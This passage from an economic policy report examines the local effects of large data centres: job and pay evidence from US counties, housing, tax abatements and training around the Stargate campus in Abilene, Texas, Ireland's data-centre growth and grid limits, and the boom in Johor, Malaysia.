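In Bahar and Wright's draft, information workers' average pay rose by 19 per cent in hyperscale counties but did not rise in colocation counties. This suggests that the new jobs were technical, but it does not show who filled them. Specialists moving in from elsewhere would raise the local average even if no resident learned new skills. The draft found no effect on population growth, which makes large-scale migration unlikely, but a few hundred specialists would be too few to detect in population figures, and others could commute.

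New workplaces are a better sign that a data centre has created business for other firms. Six years after the first opening, hyperscale counties had 26 per cent more information establishments and 18 per cent more construction establishments than their synthetic controls, but only 12 hyperscale counties had data for that year. An establishment is any place of work, so a national contractor's new branch office counts the same as a company started by a former technician. Unlike the Costa Rican tax records, the American data do not show which firms sold to the investor.

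The revision's increase in telecommunications jobs suggests some demand for people who install fibre and manage networks, whose skills are useful to other employers. In Texas, however, Hicks and colleagues found no lasting growth in professional and technical services, the category that would include any engineering firms and consultants a data centre had helped to create.

Official statistics reported in Foote (2025), *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%*, show that national employment in data centres grew by more than 60 per cent between 2016 and 2023, but the growth was uneven across the country and men hold most of the jobs. In Virginia the gap between men's and women's shares of the workforce widened from 20 to 30 percentage points in 2018. The gap was even larger at newer firms, so the jobs they bring to a region may not be equally open to all its residents.

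Researchers could get better evidence by following people who have worked at a data centre. They could do this with the Census Bureau programme that supplied some of Bahar and Wright's pay data, because it links individual workers to their employers over time.

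## Abilene, Texas: a city that hosts an AI training campus

Abilene is a city of about 126,000 people, three hours' drive west of Dallas. Most of the county data predate large AI campuses like the one it hosts. The campus is the first site of Stargate, through which OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank plan to spend $500bn on data centres for AI.

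### Owners, users and capacity

Several companies control different parts of the campus. Lancium, an energy company, owns the land and builds the substations, according to the city's development agency (Development Corporation of Abilene, 2025). Crusoe, a data-centre developer, leases part of the land and constructs the buildings for its tenant, Oracle. Oracle also owns the chips, which OpenAI uses, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Crusoe probably runs the site's gas plant too, since it listed turbine operators among the jobs it expected to create (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). The city owns none of this, so it can gain only through jobs, local spending and tax.

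In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the campus had 824 MW of power for its computing equipment, more than eight times as much as the 100 MW site in the earlier example. It put the campus's capital cost at $31.2bn. Lancium's two substations would have a combined capacity of 1.2 GW.

The plans changed a good deal along the way:

| Date | Plan | Investment | Permanent jobs promised |
|---|---|---|---|
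| December 2021 | A Lancium campus of 200 MW, with room to grow past 1 GW | $2.4bn over 20 years | 57 |
| November 2024 | Two buildings, about 1m square feet | $3.4bn | 100 |
| May 2025 | Eight buildings, 4m square feet | $47bn | 400 |
| December 2025 | A ninth building, 738,000 square feet | A further $6.3bn | Not stated |

The first two rows come from TEDC (2021) and TEDC (2024), notices by the Texas association of development agencies. The third comes from the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025). The last row comes from a state building record, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025), which lists April 2027 as the completion date.

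Between 2021 and May 2025 the planned investment grew about twentyfold, but the number of permanent jobs grew only sevenfold.

### Electricity and water

The campus connects directly to ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas. Oracle (2025) says in a fact sheet that this connection lets the campus draw mainly on the region's renewable power. But the site also has ten gas turbines, Simon (2026) reports in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*. Simon found that Texas regulators were letting AI data centres start up thousands of new pollution sources without public notice or an environmental review.

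At the rates Epoch AI uses for a typical American site, 824 MW of computing would use about 5.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, costing nearly $490m. ERCOT has no capacity auction like PJM's, so a new data centre affects other customers mainly through wholesale prices and the cost of power lines. Texans also worry about reliability. The Texas Tribune (2026) notes that ERCOT cut power to millions of people during a winter storm in 2021.

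Crusoe describes the cooling system as a closed loop, which reuses water instead of evaporating it. This should keep the site's own water use low, but the power stations that supply it and the thousands of builders in the city also use water.

### Builders and permanent staff

In an award entry, *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025), the Development Corporation of Abilene reported that more than 3,000 builders were on the site each day in August 2025 and said it expected the number to reach nearly 5,000. By February 2026 about 6,000 workers had moved to Abilene for the project, according to KACU's *Community organizers want more done to address Abilene housing shortage* (2026). In August Oracle told the Austin radio station KUT that the project had created 9,000 construction jobs (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*, 2026). That figure may include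 everyone who has worked on the site, in which case fewer than 9,000 people worked there at any one time.

Thousands of these workers came from other states. Some local electricians joined them for the higher pay. Scotty Wristen, who owns an electrical firm in Abilene, told The Texas Tribune that he could pay $20 an hour, while the data centre offered $35 plus overtime and a daily allowance.

If the crew averaged 4,000 people over two and a half years, construction would provide 10,000 job-years. The 400 permanent staff would need 25 years to match that.

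Four hundred staff would also mean only about one permanent job for every 2 MW, half the rate assumed in the 100 MW example.

Oracle's forecasts are higher. In 2025 it expected nearly 1,700 continuing jobs, including those at a nearby expansion, and in August 2026 it expected 1,000 at Abilene. These numbers look high beside Microsoft's. According to a 2024 report cited by Advisor Perspectives, Microsoft employed 325 people across all its Texas data centres and expected to have 791, including contractors, by the end of 2026. Oracle may need more staff for unusual work such as running a gas plant, but its figures are still forecasts.

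### Rents and homelessness

Abilene was short of homes before the project began. Gene Reed, the head of its housing authority, told TIME magazine that the shortage was about 5,600 homes (Chow, 2026, *How the AI Boom Sparked a Housing Crisis in One Texas City*). Roughly the same number of workers then arrived. Motels and caravan parks filled up, some workers slept in their cars, and the city council hurriedly approved two more caravan parks for thousands of residents.

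Rents in Abilene have risen sharply, but estimates of the increase differ. The property site Zillow put the average rent at almost $2,600 a month in August 2026, up nearly 50 per cent in a year and higher than in Austin, according to Hunt and colleagues. In the same month, CoStar's *Abilene, Texas, posts second-fastest apartment rent growth in US* (2026) reported that asking rents for apartments had risen 14 per cent in a year and 23 per cent since the Stargate announcement. CoStar's figure may be a better guide to ordinary flats, because Zillow's average probably includes more houses. Groups of workers can share houses, and landlords have turned some into short-term lets. One tenant said his landlord had ended his lease to offer the house on Airbnb for $7,000 a month.

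Rent of $2,600 a month would take 75 per cent of the gross pay of a full-time electrician earning $20 an hour, and 54 per cent of the $57,600 salary that the tax agreements set for permanent staff. Someone with a new job at the campus could therefore struggle to rent an average home nearby.

Poorer residents have had the most trouble finding housing. The housing authority gives some of them vouchers to help with rent, which usually expire if they don't find a home within 90 days. Reed told Chow that the share of clients who find one in time had fallen from about 80 per cent to around 50 per cent. Michael Prado, who works at a shelter, said the limit for one of these families was $1,020 a month including bills, and he could no longer find anything at that price. Whole families have started to arrive at shelters and camps. More than 100 new students at Abilene Christian University had nowhere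 to live two months before term, so the university planned to reopen a hall it had intended to demolish.

Abilene's three universities and its air force base, which expects to expand, also add to the demand for housing. The campus brought in more tenants, but it also slowed the building of new homes by hiring the electricians who would have wired them. Gene Lantrip, a local builder, told The Texas Tribune that his houses now took two months longer to finish.

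The city has approved a 1,000-home project. If the homes open after most of the builders leave, rents may fall sharply, which would help tenants but hurt anyone who bought property at the peak.

### The city's case

City leaders expect higher tax revenue and more trade to outweigh these costs. In 2025 Abilene's sales-tax revenue was 40 per cent above its average for the previous four years, according to the chamber of commerce. Misty Mayo, head of the development corporation, argues that the new revenue will pay for roads and attract shops. Oracle's *'Mid-Sized and Mighty'* (2026), an interview with her, acknowledges that residents are worried about housing and infrastructure.

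Businesses in the city centre gave Hunt and colleagues mixed reports. An employee at a brewery had noticed many more customers from the data centre, but staff at a theatre, a coffee shop and a delicatessen had not. A bookshop owner thought that the area had started to recover long before the campus. Sales tax from builders will fall when they leave, so the property tax matters more in the long run.

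The development corporation expects the eight buildings to bring the city $22.6m a year for 20 years, equal to 32 per cent of its property-tax budget. Surrounding Taylor County would get $18m. Abilene needs $110m of street repairs, and its latest budget had only $7m for them. The Texas Tribune reports that many other small Texas cities also have tight budgets and that state law limits their ability to raise more revenue.

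The school district could gain far more than the city. The Perryman Group's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025) forecasts $166.7m a year in extra property tax for the district and $21.6m for the city. These figures include tax from growth elsewhere in the local economy, so they depend on the consultancy's multipliers. The district will keep only part of the increase, because Texas reduces state aid to school districts, or takes some of their revenue, as local property values rise.

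### What Abilene gave up

During 2025, Abilene's council agreed to forgo 85 per cent of the property tax on most of the expansion. Citizen Portal's *City Council approves 14 tax abatement agreements for development projects* (2025), an automated summary of a council meeting, describes ten-year agreements. According to Chow, the companies must spend more than $3bn and employ over 400 people at $57,600 a year each.

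The spending condition is easy to meet, because $3bn is only about 6 per cent of the planned investment. The jobs condition is harder to meet, and it makes the promised 400 jobs a legal requirement.

The penalty for breaking that requirement is less certain. The Texas Legislature's *Property Redevelopment and Tax Abatement Act*, which governs local abatements, requires a clawback if the owner fails to build what it promised, but not if it falls short on jobs. Repayment for a job shortfall therefore depends on what each city negotiates.

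The $22.6m forecast gives a rough idea of the cost. If it represents the 15 per cent of tax that remains after the abatement, the full bill would be about $151m a year and the city would be giving up $128m of it. That is $320,000 a year for each of the 400 jobs, more than five times the salary. But the forecast covers 20 years and the agreements last ten, so if the $22.6m is an average that includes later years at the full rate, the city is giving up less.

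Officials reply that the full tax was never available. One council member, Brian Yates, said the choice was between $4m and nothing. Whether he was right depends on whether the companies would have built in Abilene without the abatement. During the ten years of the abatement, the city collects 15 per cent of the tax. Without it, the city would collect all of the tax if the companies came anyway and none if they did not. The abatement therefore raises expected revenue over those ten years only if there was a more than 85 per cent chance that the project depended on it.

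Counting the next ten years makes the abatement look better. If the full tax bill were the same in both decades, the required chance would fall to about 43 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, because the tax on servers falls as they age. The calculation also leaves out sales tax and the costs of hosting the campus.

Crusoe was already constructing buildings in Abilene when the city announced the expansion in March 2025, and Lancium had started on the 1 GW substation. Moving the remaining buildings elsewhere would have taken time, which the Carnegie study found matters more to investors than tax. This weakens the claim that the expansion depended on the abatement. Crusoe did, however, have other places to build. In April 2026 Haskell County, also in West Texas, designated land for a Crusoe project with a first phase of about $1bn. The county's agreement with Crusoe states that the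 project would not go ahead without an abatement, but both sides agreed on that wording, so it is weak evidence of what the company would have done.

### Other Texas agreements

Abilene's jobs condition is stricter than most. *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers* (Cobler and Keemahill, 2026) examined 53 local tax agreements for 34 data centres. Roughly half of the agreements had no jobs condition. Cities and counties gave up more than $1bn, and the companies guaranteed 465 jobs in total.

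That works out at about 14 guaranteed jobs for each data centre, and more than $2m of forgone tax for each job. Companies may hire more people than they guarantee, but the city cannot require them to. Abilene's agreements alone require over 400 jobs. If the total includes these, the other 33 data centres account for fewer than 65 guaranteed jobs between them.

Many cities also negotiated privately with shell companies, according to KRGV's *Texas cities and counties forgo $1 billion in taxes to data centers* (2026). Residents therefore had little chance to object or ask for better terms before the deals were done.

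Someone also has to check that a jobs condition is met. Texas has a separate exemption from state sales tax, for which 138 data centres qualify. By July 2026 the state had audited only 20 of them and found six in breach, according to The Texas Tribune. At least four of the six had not created the required jobs. All six must repay the tax, so the clawback is enforced when an audit finds a breach. If the other 118 sites broke the rules at the same rate, about 35 more would owe money, though auditors may have started with the most doubtful cases. The state expected the exemption to cost $3.2bn over two years and acknowledged that the true cost would almost certainly be higher.

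Even after these tax breaks, data centres can bring in a lot of money. A study reported in *Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue* (Cobler, 2026) projects that they will pay $5.1bn a year in local tax across Texas by 2028. A city that grants a smaller or shorter abatement would keep more of this revenue, if the project still came.

### The freeze on new approvals

Texas had been one of the easier states to build a data centre in, but in August 2026 Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion in Active Data Center* reported a new moratorium on approvals in the state. It forecast little effect on construction already under way, which would include Abilene's ninth building. It is unclear which approvals the moratorium covers, or whether it was still in force in December.

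Such a freeze could strengthen the position of cities that already have a campus, since companies would have fewer places to move to, but it would not improve agreements those cities have already signed.

### Training and local contractors

The best-documented training in Abilene is at Wristen's firm, which lost five employees to the data centre, including some he had trained and employed for years. He tried to recruit students from electrical courses, and dozens visited his sites with their teachers, but none came back for a job. He now hires teenagers straight from high school as apprentices. He told The Texas Tribune that they make costly mistakes in the first four or five months but then improve.

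This may leave the city with more electricians. The workers who left are gaining experience on a very large site, and beginners are learning to replace them. But Wristen's firm pays for the training while the data centre gets the experienced staff. Apprentices need years to qualify, and some may leave for the campus as soon as they are useful. Texas is also making it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer their licences, which fills jobs faster than training but adds less to local skills.

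Most of the other evidence consists of announcements. The development corporation says it has brought together schools, colleges and universities to plan for the industry's needs, and that the project is already influencing what they teach. Crusoe and Lancium have promised scholarships and support for science and engineering education. Oracle says it is developing local training to help residents get good jobs. The award entry that describes the college plans does not include enrolment figures or the number of graduates hired. Texas State Technical College, which has a campus in Abilene, also aims to expand its electrical courses.

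Small local contractors that can't keep their staff are unlikely to win much of the electrical work, although the electricians' union says that electrical subcontractors receive between 45 and 70 per cent of a data centre's construction budget. There is also no evidence yet that the campus has attracted AI companies to Abilene. The Texas county study similarly found that data centres did not attract other technology employers.

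Other developers are planning data centres in neighbouring counties. These could give electricians who worked on Stargate another job within driving distance and local firms a second chance to bid. If the moratorium stops those projects, many of these workers will have to follow the travelling crews to another state.

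## Ireland: foreign computer firms, data centres and the electricity grid

Ireland has hosted foreign computer companies for about fifty years, so its record is much longer than Abilene's. It has lost factories but kept offices. Since 2010 it has also become one of Europe's main locations for data centres. Data centres used 23 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2025, according to the national statistics office, the CSO.

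### From assembly lines to data centres

Foreign computer companies first came to Ireland to make hardware. The country joined what is now the European Union (EU) in 1973, which let American manufacturers with factories there sell to European customers tariff-free, and from 1981 it taxed manufacturing profits at 10 per cent. Apple opened a factory in Cork in 1980, and Dell assembled computers in Limerick from the early 1990s. Microsoft came to Dublin in 1985 to copy programs onto disks and package them, and later translated its software there.

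In the 2000s many of the new jobs were in offices. Google chose Dublin for its European headquarters in 2003 and hired people to sell advertising and support customers in many languages.

Large data centres came last. KPMG's *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026), a study for the enterprise department, estimates that capacity grew from 100 MW in 2010 to 1,543 MW in 2025. Operators liked Dublin's cool climate, its undersea cables to America and Europe, and the technology companies already there. Nine hyperscale sites now have 88 per cent of the country's capacity, and more than 99 per cent of it is in or around Dublin. Most of Ireland's data centres have foreign owners.

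### What stayed in Limerick after Dell's factory closed

In January 2009 Dell announced that it would move its Limerick assembly line to Łódź in Poland, where wages were lower. About 1,900 of its roughly 3,000 workers in the city lost their jobs. The EU later offered €14.8m to help about 2,400 people laid off by Dell or its suppliers.

Dell kept about 1,000 people in Limerick to run engineering, purchasing and logistics for its European business. As with Intel in Costa Rica, the office and engineering work outlasted the production line. Office and engineering skills were probably also easier to use elsewhere, since most manufacturers need purchasing managers but few need people who can assemble computers quickly. Suppliers that had learned to deliver parts at short notice could look for other customers, but those that mainly packed Dell's boxes had little to offer anyone else.

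A data centre is harder to move than an assembly line because much of its value lies in the building and its grid connection. The Irish government argues that data centres also keep their owners' office staff in the country.

### Data-centre jobs and office jobs

The job figures in this debate range from 3,300 to 876,000. KPMG's study contains all of them, but they count different people.

| Jobs in 2024 | Who is included |
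|---|---|
| 3,300 | People who run data centres, such as technicians and facility managers |
| 8,300 | The same people, plus jobs at suppliers and from workers' spending |
| 19,500 | All of these, plus about 11,200 jobs linked to construction |
| More than 20,000 | All Irish staff of foreign companies that operate data centres, including office staff |
| 876,000 | Jobs in six sectors that KPMG considers dependent on data centres in Ireland |

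The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Large Energy User Action Plan* gives 21,000 as the number of people who work for companies that operate data centres. When the plan was published, the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, told reporters that data centres employed 21,000 people directly, according to The Irish Times' *New plan for large energy users envisages almost €19bn investment* (2026). If KPMG's estimate that 3,300 people run data centres is right, at most about one in six of those companies' employees does that work.

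The 3,300 jobs amount to 2.1 per MW, about twice the rate in the earlier 100 MW example. They pay €70,700 a year on average, against €48,000 for all Irish jobs. Construction and operation together brought in about €280m in employment taxes in 2024, or 0.6 per cent of the national total.

The 876,000 figure is much weaker. KPMG surveyed 30 data-centre customers, 23 of them in the six sectors. It asked how much of their work relied on digital services and how much needed a data centre within 10 to 50 km, then used the answers to estimate how far whole sectors depended on data centres. Only four respondents worked in health and social care. Respondents had more than 2,000 employees on average, so they may not represent small shops or care homes. Hospitals also depend on water and roads, and crediting every hospital job to water, roads and data centres alike would count the same jobs several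 times.

KPMG presents the estimate as an illustration of scale, but *Minister Burke publishes report on the economic value of data centres* (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, 2026) describes the jobs as "anchored" by data centres.

Another widely quoted figure comes from the same survey. The Irish Examiner's *Data centres 'help secure 94k Irish jobs’* reported that Ireland could lose up to 94,000 jobs if it stopped building data centres. KPMG started with 746,000 jobs that it thought needed a data centre nearby for speed, and assumed that they would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year from 2024 to 2030:

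746,000 × (1.02⁶ − 1) = about 94,000 jobs

The result matches KPMG's figure only if all of that growth disappears. This is a severe assumption, because KPMG expects data-centre capacity to grow by 19 per cent by 2030 under contracts operators have already signed. The calculation assumes no existing jobs are lost.

KPMG acknowledges that its study is not a cost-benefit analysis. Officials asked for changes to a draft, and Burke denied they had tried to suppress anything, according to The Irish Times' *‘Nothing underhanded’ in department’s changes to data centre report, says Burke* (2026). The campaign group Friends of the Earth Ireland says the deleted material included an analysis of what Ireland gives up by putting data centres ahead of housing.

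The finance department is more cautious than the enterprise department. It expects data-centre investment to have a "relatively limited impact" on employment, according to the Irish Examiner's *Employment boost from data centres 'relatively limited'*. It also warns against using the investment figures to measure domestic activity.

### Do data centres keep technology companies in Ireland?

According to the anchoring argument, a company with both its European headquarters and its data centres in Ireland would find it expensive to leave (KPMG calls such an investment "sticky"), and other technology companies then come because they want fast connections to the same sites. KPMG adds that if companies had to run their systems abroad, the engineers who maintain them might eventually follow, and then the rest of the office.

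The industry makes a similar case. The economist Jim Power and Gerard O'Neill of Amárach Research argue that limits on building data centres threaten foreign investment, and that the centres play a critical role in Ireland's corporate tax windfall (Irish Examiner, *Irish data centres 'demonised' despite their 'critical role' in ICT sector*). In October 2026 a lobbyist warned that delays in grid connections were deterring developers (The Irish Times, *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry*, 2026).

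The order of events does not fit this argument well. Apple, Microsoft and Google all had large Irish operations before 2010, when the country had only 100 MW of data centres. Companies can also put their offices and data centres in different countries. Amazon built many data centres around Dublin while keeping its European headquarters in Luxembourg. Apple dropped plans for an €850m data centre in County Galway in 2018, after a long planning dispute, but kept its European headquarters in Cork.

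Ireland's other attractions better explain the early arrivals. It has taxed most company profits at 12.5 per cent since 2003, although the largest groups now pay 15 per cent. It is in the EU, its workers speak English, and many of them have experience in technology companies. Foreign multinationals paid 88 per cent of Irish corporation tax in 2023, according to AlgorithmWatch's *What Ireland’s Data Center Crisis Means for the EU’s AI Sovereignty Plans*. That share reflects how much profit they report in Ireland, which a low tax rate would encourage, but it is weak evidence of where their computers are.

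Export figures have the same problem. KPMG estimates that foreign-owned companies exported €262bn of computer services from Ireland in 2024, but notes that a company can sell through its Irish office and provide the service from a data centre elsewhere.

Few developers have been able to get new connections in Dublin since 2021, but operators could still expand under older contracts, and their electricity use rose by 91 per cent between 2021 and 2025. Even if technology companies stayed during those years, that doesn't show that they would stay without room to grow. A better test would compare hiring at companies that could not get a connection with hiring at similar companies that could.

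Data centres probably give companies that came to Ireland for tax, staff and access to the EU one more reason to stay. That reason is stronger for the smaller group that needs computing nearby, such as operators of payment systems and telephone networks. They mostly use colocation and company-owned sites, which make up less than an eighth of Irish data-centre capacity.

### Irish contractors abroad

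Ireland has better evidence of lasting skills in construction. Irish-owned companies earned about €2.1bn in 2024 from building data centres elsewhere in Europe, according to estimates from the state agency Enterprise Ireland in KPMG's study. That was about 40 per cent of all exports by Irish high-tech construction firms, which also build factories for chips and medicines. Irish companies working on data centres abroad include Mercury, Kirby and Winthrop, and the main markets include Germany, Spain and the Nordic countries.

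KPMG also surveyed 30 suppliers. The Irish-owned firms among them had about 6,250 staff in Ireland working on data centres, nearly twice the number who operate the country's data centres.

These firms have found work abroad while construction in Ireland has slowed. Data-centre construction supported 26,300 Irish jobs in 2020 and 11,200 in 2024, and KPMG expects the number to fall to zero by 2030 if developers get no new grid connections. There is no comparable evidence that Abilene's contractors can win work elsewhere. Irish firms are visiting contractors in the German and Spanish towns where they build, and local firms there may learn much less.

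It is harder to say how much of this success came from data centres in Ireland. Contractors had a rare chance to practise on 32 hyperscale buildings near Dublin, working for a few large American customers that were also building across Europe. A firm that had satisfied Microsoft in Dublin could cite that work when bidding for Microsoft's next project in another country.

But Irish contractors had already built Intel's chip plants and many drug factories, which need clean rooms, reliable power and precise cooling. About 60 per cent of high-tech construction exports still come from work other than European data centres. Demand was growing quickly in other countries, and the limits on grid connections in Dublin gave contractors a reason to seek work there.

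Economists could separate these causes by applying the method of the Costa Rican supplier study to contractors' exports after their first Irish data centre. Until someone does, the most plausible reading is that data centres helped already skilled firms enter a new market. A country without such firms would probably gain less.

The €2.1bn also overstates Ireland's income from this work, because it measures sales, and contractors spend part of that money on materials and workers in the countries where they build.

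### Why Dublin's grid is full

Data centres accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in Ireland's metered electricity use between 2015 and 2025. Their consumption rose from 1,240 to 7,663 gigawatt-hours (GWh, or millions of kilowatt-hours), according to the Central Statistics Office (CSO). Households used 28 per cent of the national total in 2025, only slightly more than data centres did.

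This growth has slowed the move away from fossil fuels. Between 2017 and 2023 data centres absorbed all of Ireland's additional wind power, according to a report by Hannah Daly of University College Cork, described in The Irish Times' *Data centre boom under AI growth in Ireland threatening climate targets* (2024). Without the extra demand, that wind power could have replaced gas and coal. Water is a smaller concern, as data centres use about 0.13 per cent of the public supply.

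Dublin could accept so many data centres because of power lines from the 1970s and 1980s. *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026), by the grid operator EirGrid, explains that two 400-kilovolt lines from Moneypoint, a power station on the west coast, gave the capital much more capacity than it needed at the time. EirGrid has since signed contracts for about 2 GW of data centres without major new lines, and most of the spare capacity is gone.

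Around the end of 2021 EirGrid told developers that it would offer no new connections in the Dublin region until 2028. It agreed to consider applications case by case after the head of IDA Ireland, the state agency for foreign investment, contacted its chief executive, according to Business Post's *Eirgrid U-turn on data centres after IDA chief intervenes*. Little changed in practice. *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, calls the strict rules that the energy regulator introduced in November 2021 a de facto moratorium.

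The Irish grid's small size and isolation add another difficulty. Peak demand on the whole island is only about 7.5 GW, and no alternating-current lines connect it to the rest of Europe. When the voltage dips, data centres can suddenly stop drawing power to protect their equipment. Supply then exceeds demand, which disturbs the frequency of the whole system. EirGrid warns that the rapidly changing demand of AI data centres could also make the grid less stable.

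### The regulator's conditions for new connections

The regulator, the CRU, published its current policy in December 2025. It replaced the 2021 rules with conditions that a developer can plan for:

- The data centre must have generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the maximum power it may draw from the grid. This equipment must also take part in the wholesale electricity market.
- New renewable projects in the Republic of Ireland must produce at least 80 per cent of the electricity the site uses in a year. Developers have six years to get them running, and cannot count projects that received support under state schemes.
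- Grid operators must check whether the specific location has enough capacity, instead of ruling out whole regions.

DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) notes that the generation and renewable conditions apply to data centres with a connection above 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW).

For a site that draws 100 MW all year, the renewable condition means:

100 MW × 8,760 hours × 80% = about 701 GWh a year

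A wind farm that produces 30 per cent of its maximum output on average would need a capacity of about 267 MW to supply this. The condition has to be met over the year as a whole rather than in every hour, so on a still night the data centre would depend largely on other power plants. KPMG accepts that many of these will burn fossil fuels until Ireland has enough storage or other low-carbon supply.

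The generation condition is also one reason Dublin remains closed. When a fault occurs, such as a damaged cable, nearby generators send a surge of current towards it, and circuit breakers must cut that current off. Each new generator makes the surge larger, and the breakers in Dublin are already under strain. EirGrid therefore considers the region "fully constrained". A developer there must provide a generator, but the grid can't safely accept one until EirGrid builds more 400-kilovolt lines.

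EirGrid thinks that Galway, Limerick and Cork could each take 50 to 100 MW of data-centre demand, probably from the mid-2030s. At the national average of 2.1 operating jobs per MW, a data centre of that size in Limerick would employ about 100 to 210 people, compared with the 1,900 jobs that Dell cut there in 2009.

EirGrid's market survey found developers interested in building another 5.8 GW of data-centre capacity by 2040, according to University College Cork's *Hannah Daly speaks at Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ireland's existing data centres use about 57 per cent of the electricity they would need if they ran at full capacity all year. At the same rate, another 5.8 GW would use about 29,000 GWh a year, close to the 33,000 GWh the whole country used in 2025.

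Many of these projects will never be built, but EirGrid forecasts cited by the CRU show that contracts already signed are enough to raise data centres' share of electricity demand to 31 per cent by 2034. These forecasts may be too high. They put data-centre demand in 2025 at 9,400 GWh, while the CSO measured about 7,700 GWh. The two figures may not cover exactly the same sites, however.

### What else 100 MW could supply

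A data centre that draws 100 MW continuously uses 876 GWh a year, or 2.7 per cent of Ireland's metered consumption in 2025. The table shows what else the same electricity could power, using round figures for typical consumption.

| Other use | Electricity needed per year | Number supplied by 876 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, for ordinary household use | 4,200 kilowatt-hours each | About 209,000 |
| Heat pumps, each heating one home | 4,000 kilowatt-hours each | About 219,000 |
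| Electric cars, each driven 15,000 km | 2,700 kilowatt-hours each | About 324,000 |

The first figure is much higher than the 75,000 American homes mentioned earlier because Irish homes use less than half as much electricity. It is also based on constant use at the full 100 MW. A 100 MW site running at the Irish average of 57 per cent of capacity would use as much electricity as about 118,000 Irish homes.

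Annual totals of electricity use do not show peak demand. If each home draws 1 kW on a winter evening, 100 MW of grid capacity can serve only 100,000 homes. Electric cars are easier for the grid to supply because many owners can charge them overnight.

Other employers may also need the grid capacity. If a factory with a 10 MW connection employed more than 21 people, it would provide more jobs per MW than a data centre, which provides 2.1.

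A data centre displaces these other uses only if the country cannot add power plants and lines quickly enough. This is a real risk around Dublin, where new housing, heat pumps and electric cars will need the same network. The government's plan for grid investment up to 2030 includes no capacity for data centres beyond existing contracts. The new conditions should reduce the burden on other users by making developers add their own supply, but they do not apply to the 2 GW of data centres that already have contracts.

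## Johor, Malaysia: rapid growth, imported equipment and limited water

Singapore stopped approving large data centres in 2019. Data centres were then using 7 per cent of its electricity (Chandler, 2025, *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom*). Many developers moved across the strait to Johor, Malaysia's southernmost state.

Johor had almost no data centres in 2020, but by 2024 it had about 80 per cent of Malaysia's operating capacity, according to AMRO's *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* (2026). AMRO is a regional body that monitors the economies of South-East Asia, China, Japan and South Korea. AMRO accepts that the boom has helped the country's growth, but questions how many lasting jobs it will bring.

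### Why developers chose Johor

Singapore ended its pause in 2022 but set sustainability conditions, which AMRO thinks the largest cloud companies may find uneconomic. The release of ChatGPT later that year increased demand for AI training, which can be done far from users. Johor had cheap land, and Malaysia had the lowest average electricity price of the five leading South-East Asian economies that AMRO compared.

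Malaysia also offered faster grid connections. Chandler reports that Tenaga Nasional, the national electricity company, began a programme in 2023 to cut the wait from more than three years to 12 months. If delay costs as much in Malaysia as the Carnegie study estimated for America, connecting a 100 MW site two years sooner would be worth roughly $1bn.

Data centres in Johor can reach Singapore's undersea cables over land, and their operators can call in specialists from Singapore for urgent repairs. Malaysia also welcomes American and Chinese investors. Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance and Tencent all have sites in Johor, according to Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom*. Some of this demand could disappear if the United States tightened its controls on chip exports.

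A state official told Nikkei Asia in 2025 that Johor had 15 operating data centres, 11 under construction and 25 more with approval, for a combined 5.3 GW. Companies may not build all the planned centres. The property companies UEM Sunrise and Logos dropped a 350 MW project a year after announcing it, and analysts told Nikkei Asia that some operators were building before they had found tenants.

### Cyberjaya, an earlier technology city

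Malaysia had tried to create a technology hub before. In the late 1990s the government founded Cyberjaya, a new city south of Kuala Lumpur. It attracted universities, back offices and data centres, but never became the rival to Silicon Valley that its planners wanted.

AMRO attributes the Klang Valley's long history of data centres to Cyberjaya. The valley, which surrounds Kuala Lumpur, has many data centres, but most are small.

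| Region, 2024 | Operating data centres | Total capacity | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | 12 | 397 MW | 33 MW |
| Klang Valley, including Cyberjaya | 37 | 107 MW | 3 MW |
| Rest of Malaysia | 5 | 1 MW | 0.2 MW |

The largest sites went to Johor, which is next to Singapore but had almost no experience with data centres, rather than to Cyberjaya, which had more than twenty years of experience. A government that builds up a skilled cluster can't assume that the next wave of data centres will go there.

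### What stays in Malaysia

AMRO estimates that Malaysia captures only about 30 per cent of the value added from capital spending on data centres. Most of this comes from construction, which benefits producers of cement, steel and glass. Malaysia captures about 70 per cent of the value added from operating spending, mainly from rent and utilities.

The table applies both shares to the earlier example of a 100 MW site, where electricity cost $59m a year. *Powering the digital future*, a study by the consultancy BCG (Meyer, Rival and colleagues, 2025), puts electricity at usually 70 to 80 per cent of operating costs, so the table uses an assumed total of $80m a year.

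| Phase | Spending | Domestic share | Stays in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and equipping the site | $4.4bn | 30 per cent | $1.32bn |
| Running it for one year | $80m | 70 per cent | $56m |
| Running it for twenty years | $1.6bn | 70 per cent | $1.12bn |

A larger share of spending stays in Malaysia during operation than during construction, but the amounts are much smaller. Operation would take almost 24 years to add as much to Malaysian income as construction did. Replacing servers over that time would add billions more in spending, mostly on imports.

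Even the $1.32bn is probably too high for an AI site. The example allows only $1.4bn for everything except computing hardware, and AMRO finds that Malaysia also imports most of its power and cooling equipment. The 30 per cent estimate may describe sites with cheaper computers. If Malaysian firms and workers earned 30 per cent of the $1.4bn alone, they would receive $420m, less than a tenth of the total investment.

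Some of the operating income may also leave the country. Two of Johor's large landlords, DayOne and Princeton Digital Group, have their headquarters in Singapore. Rent paid to them counts towards Malaysia's gross domestic product (GDP), but the profit can go abroad, as Intel's did in Costa Rica. AMRO thinks most spending on rent and utilities reaches domestic companies, but this seems more plausible for electricity than for rent.

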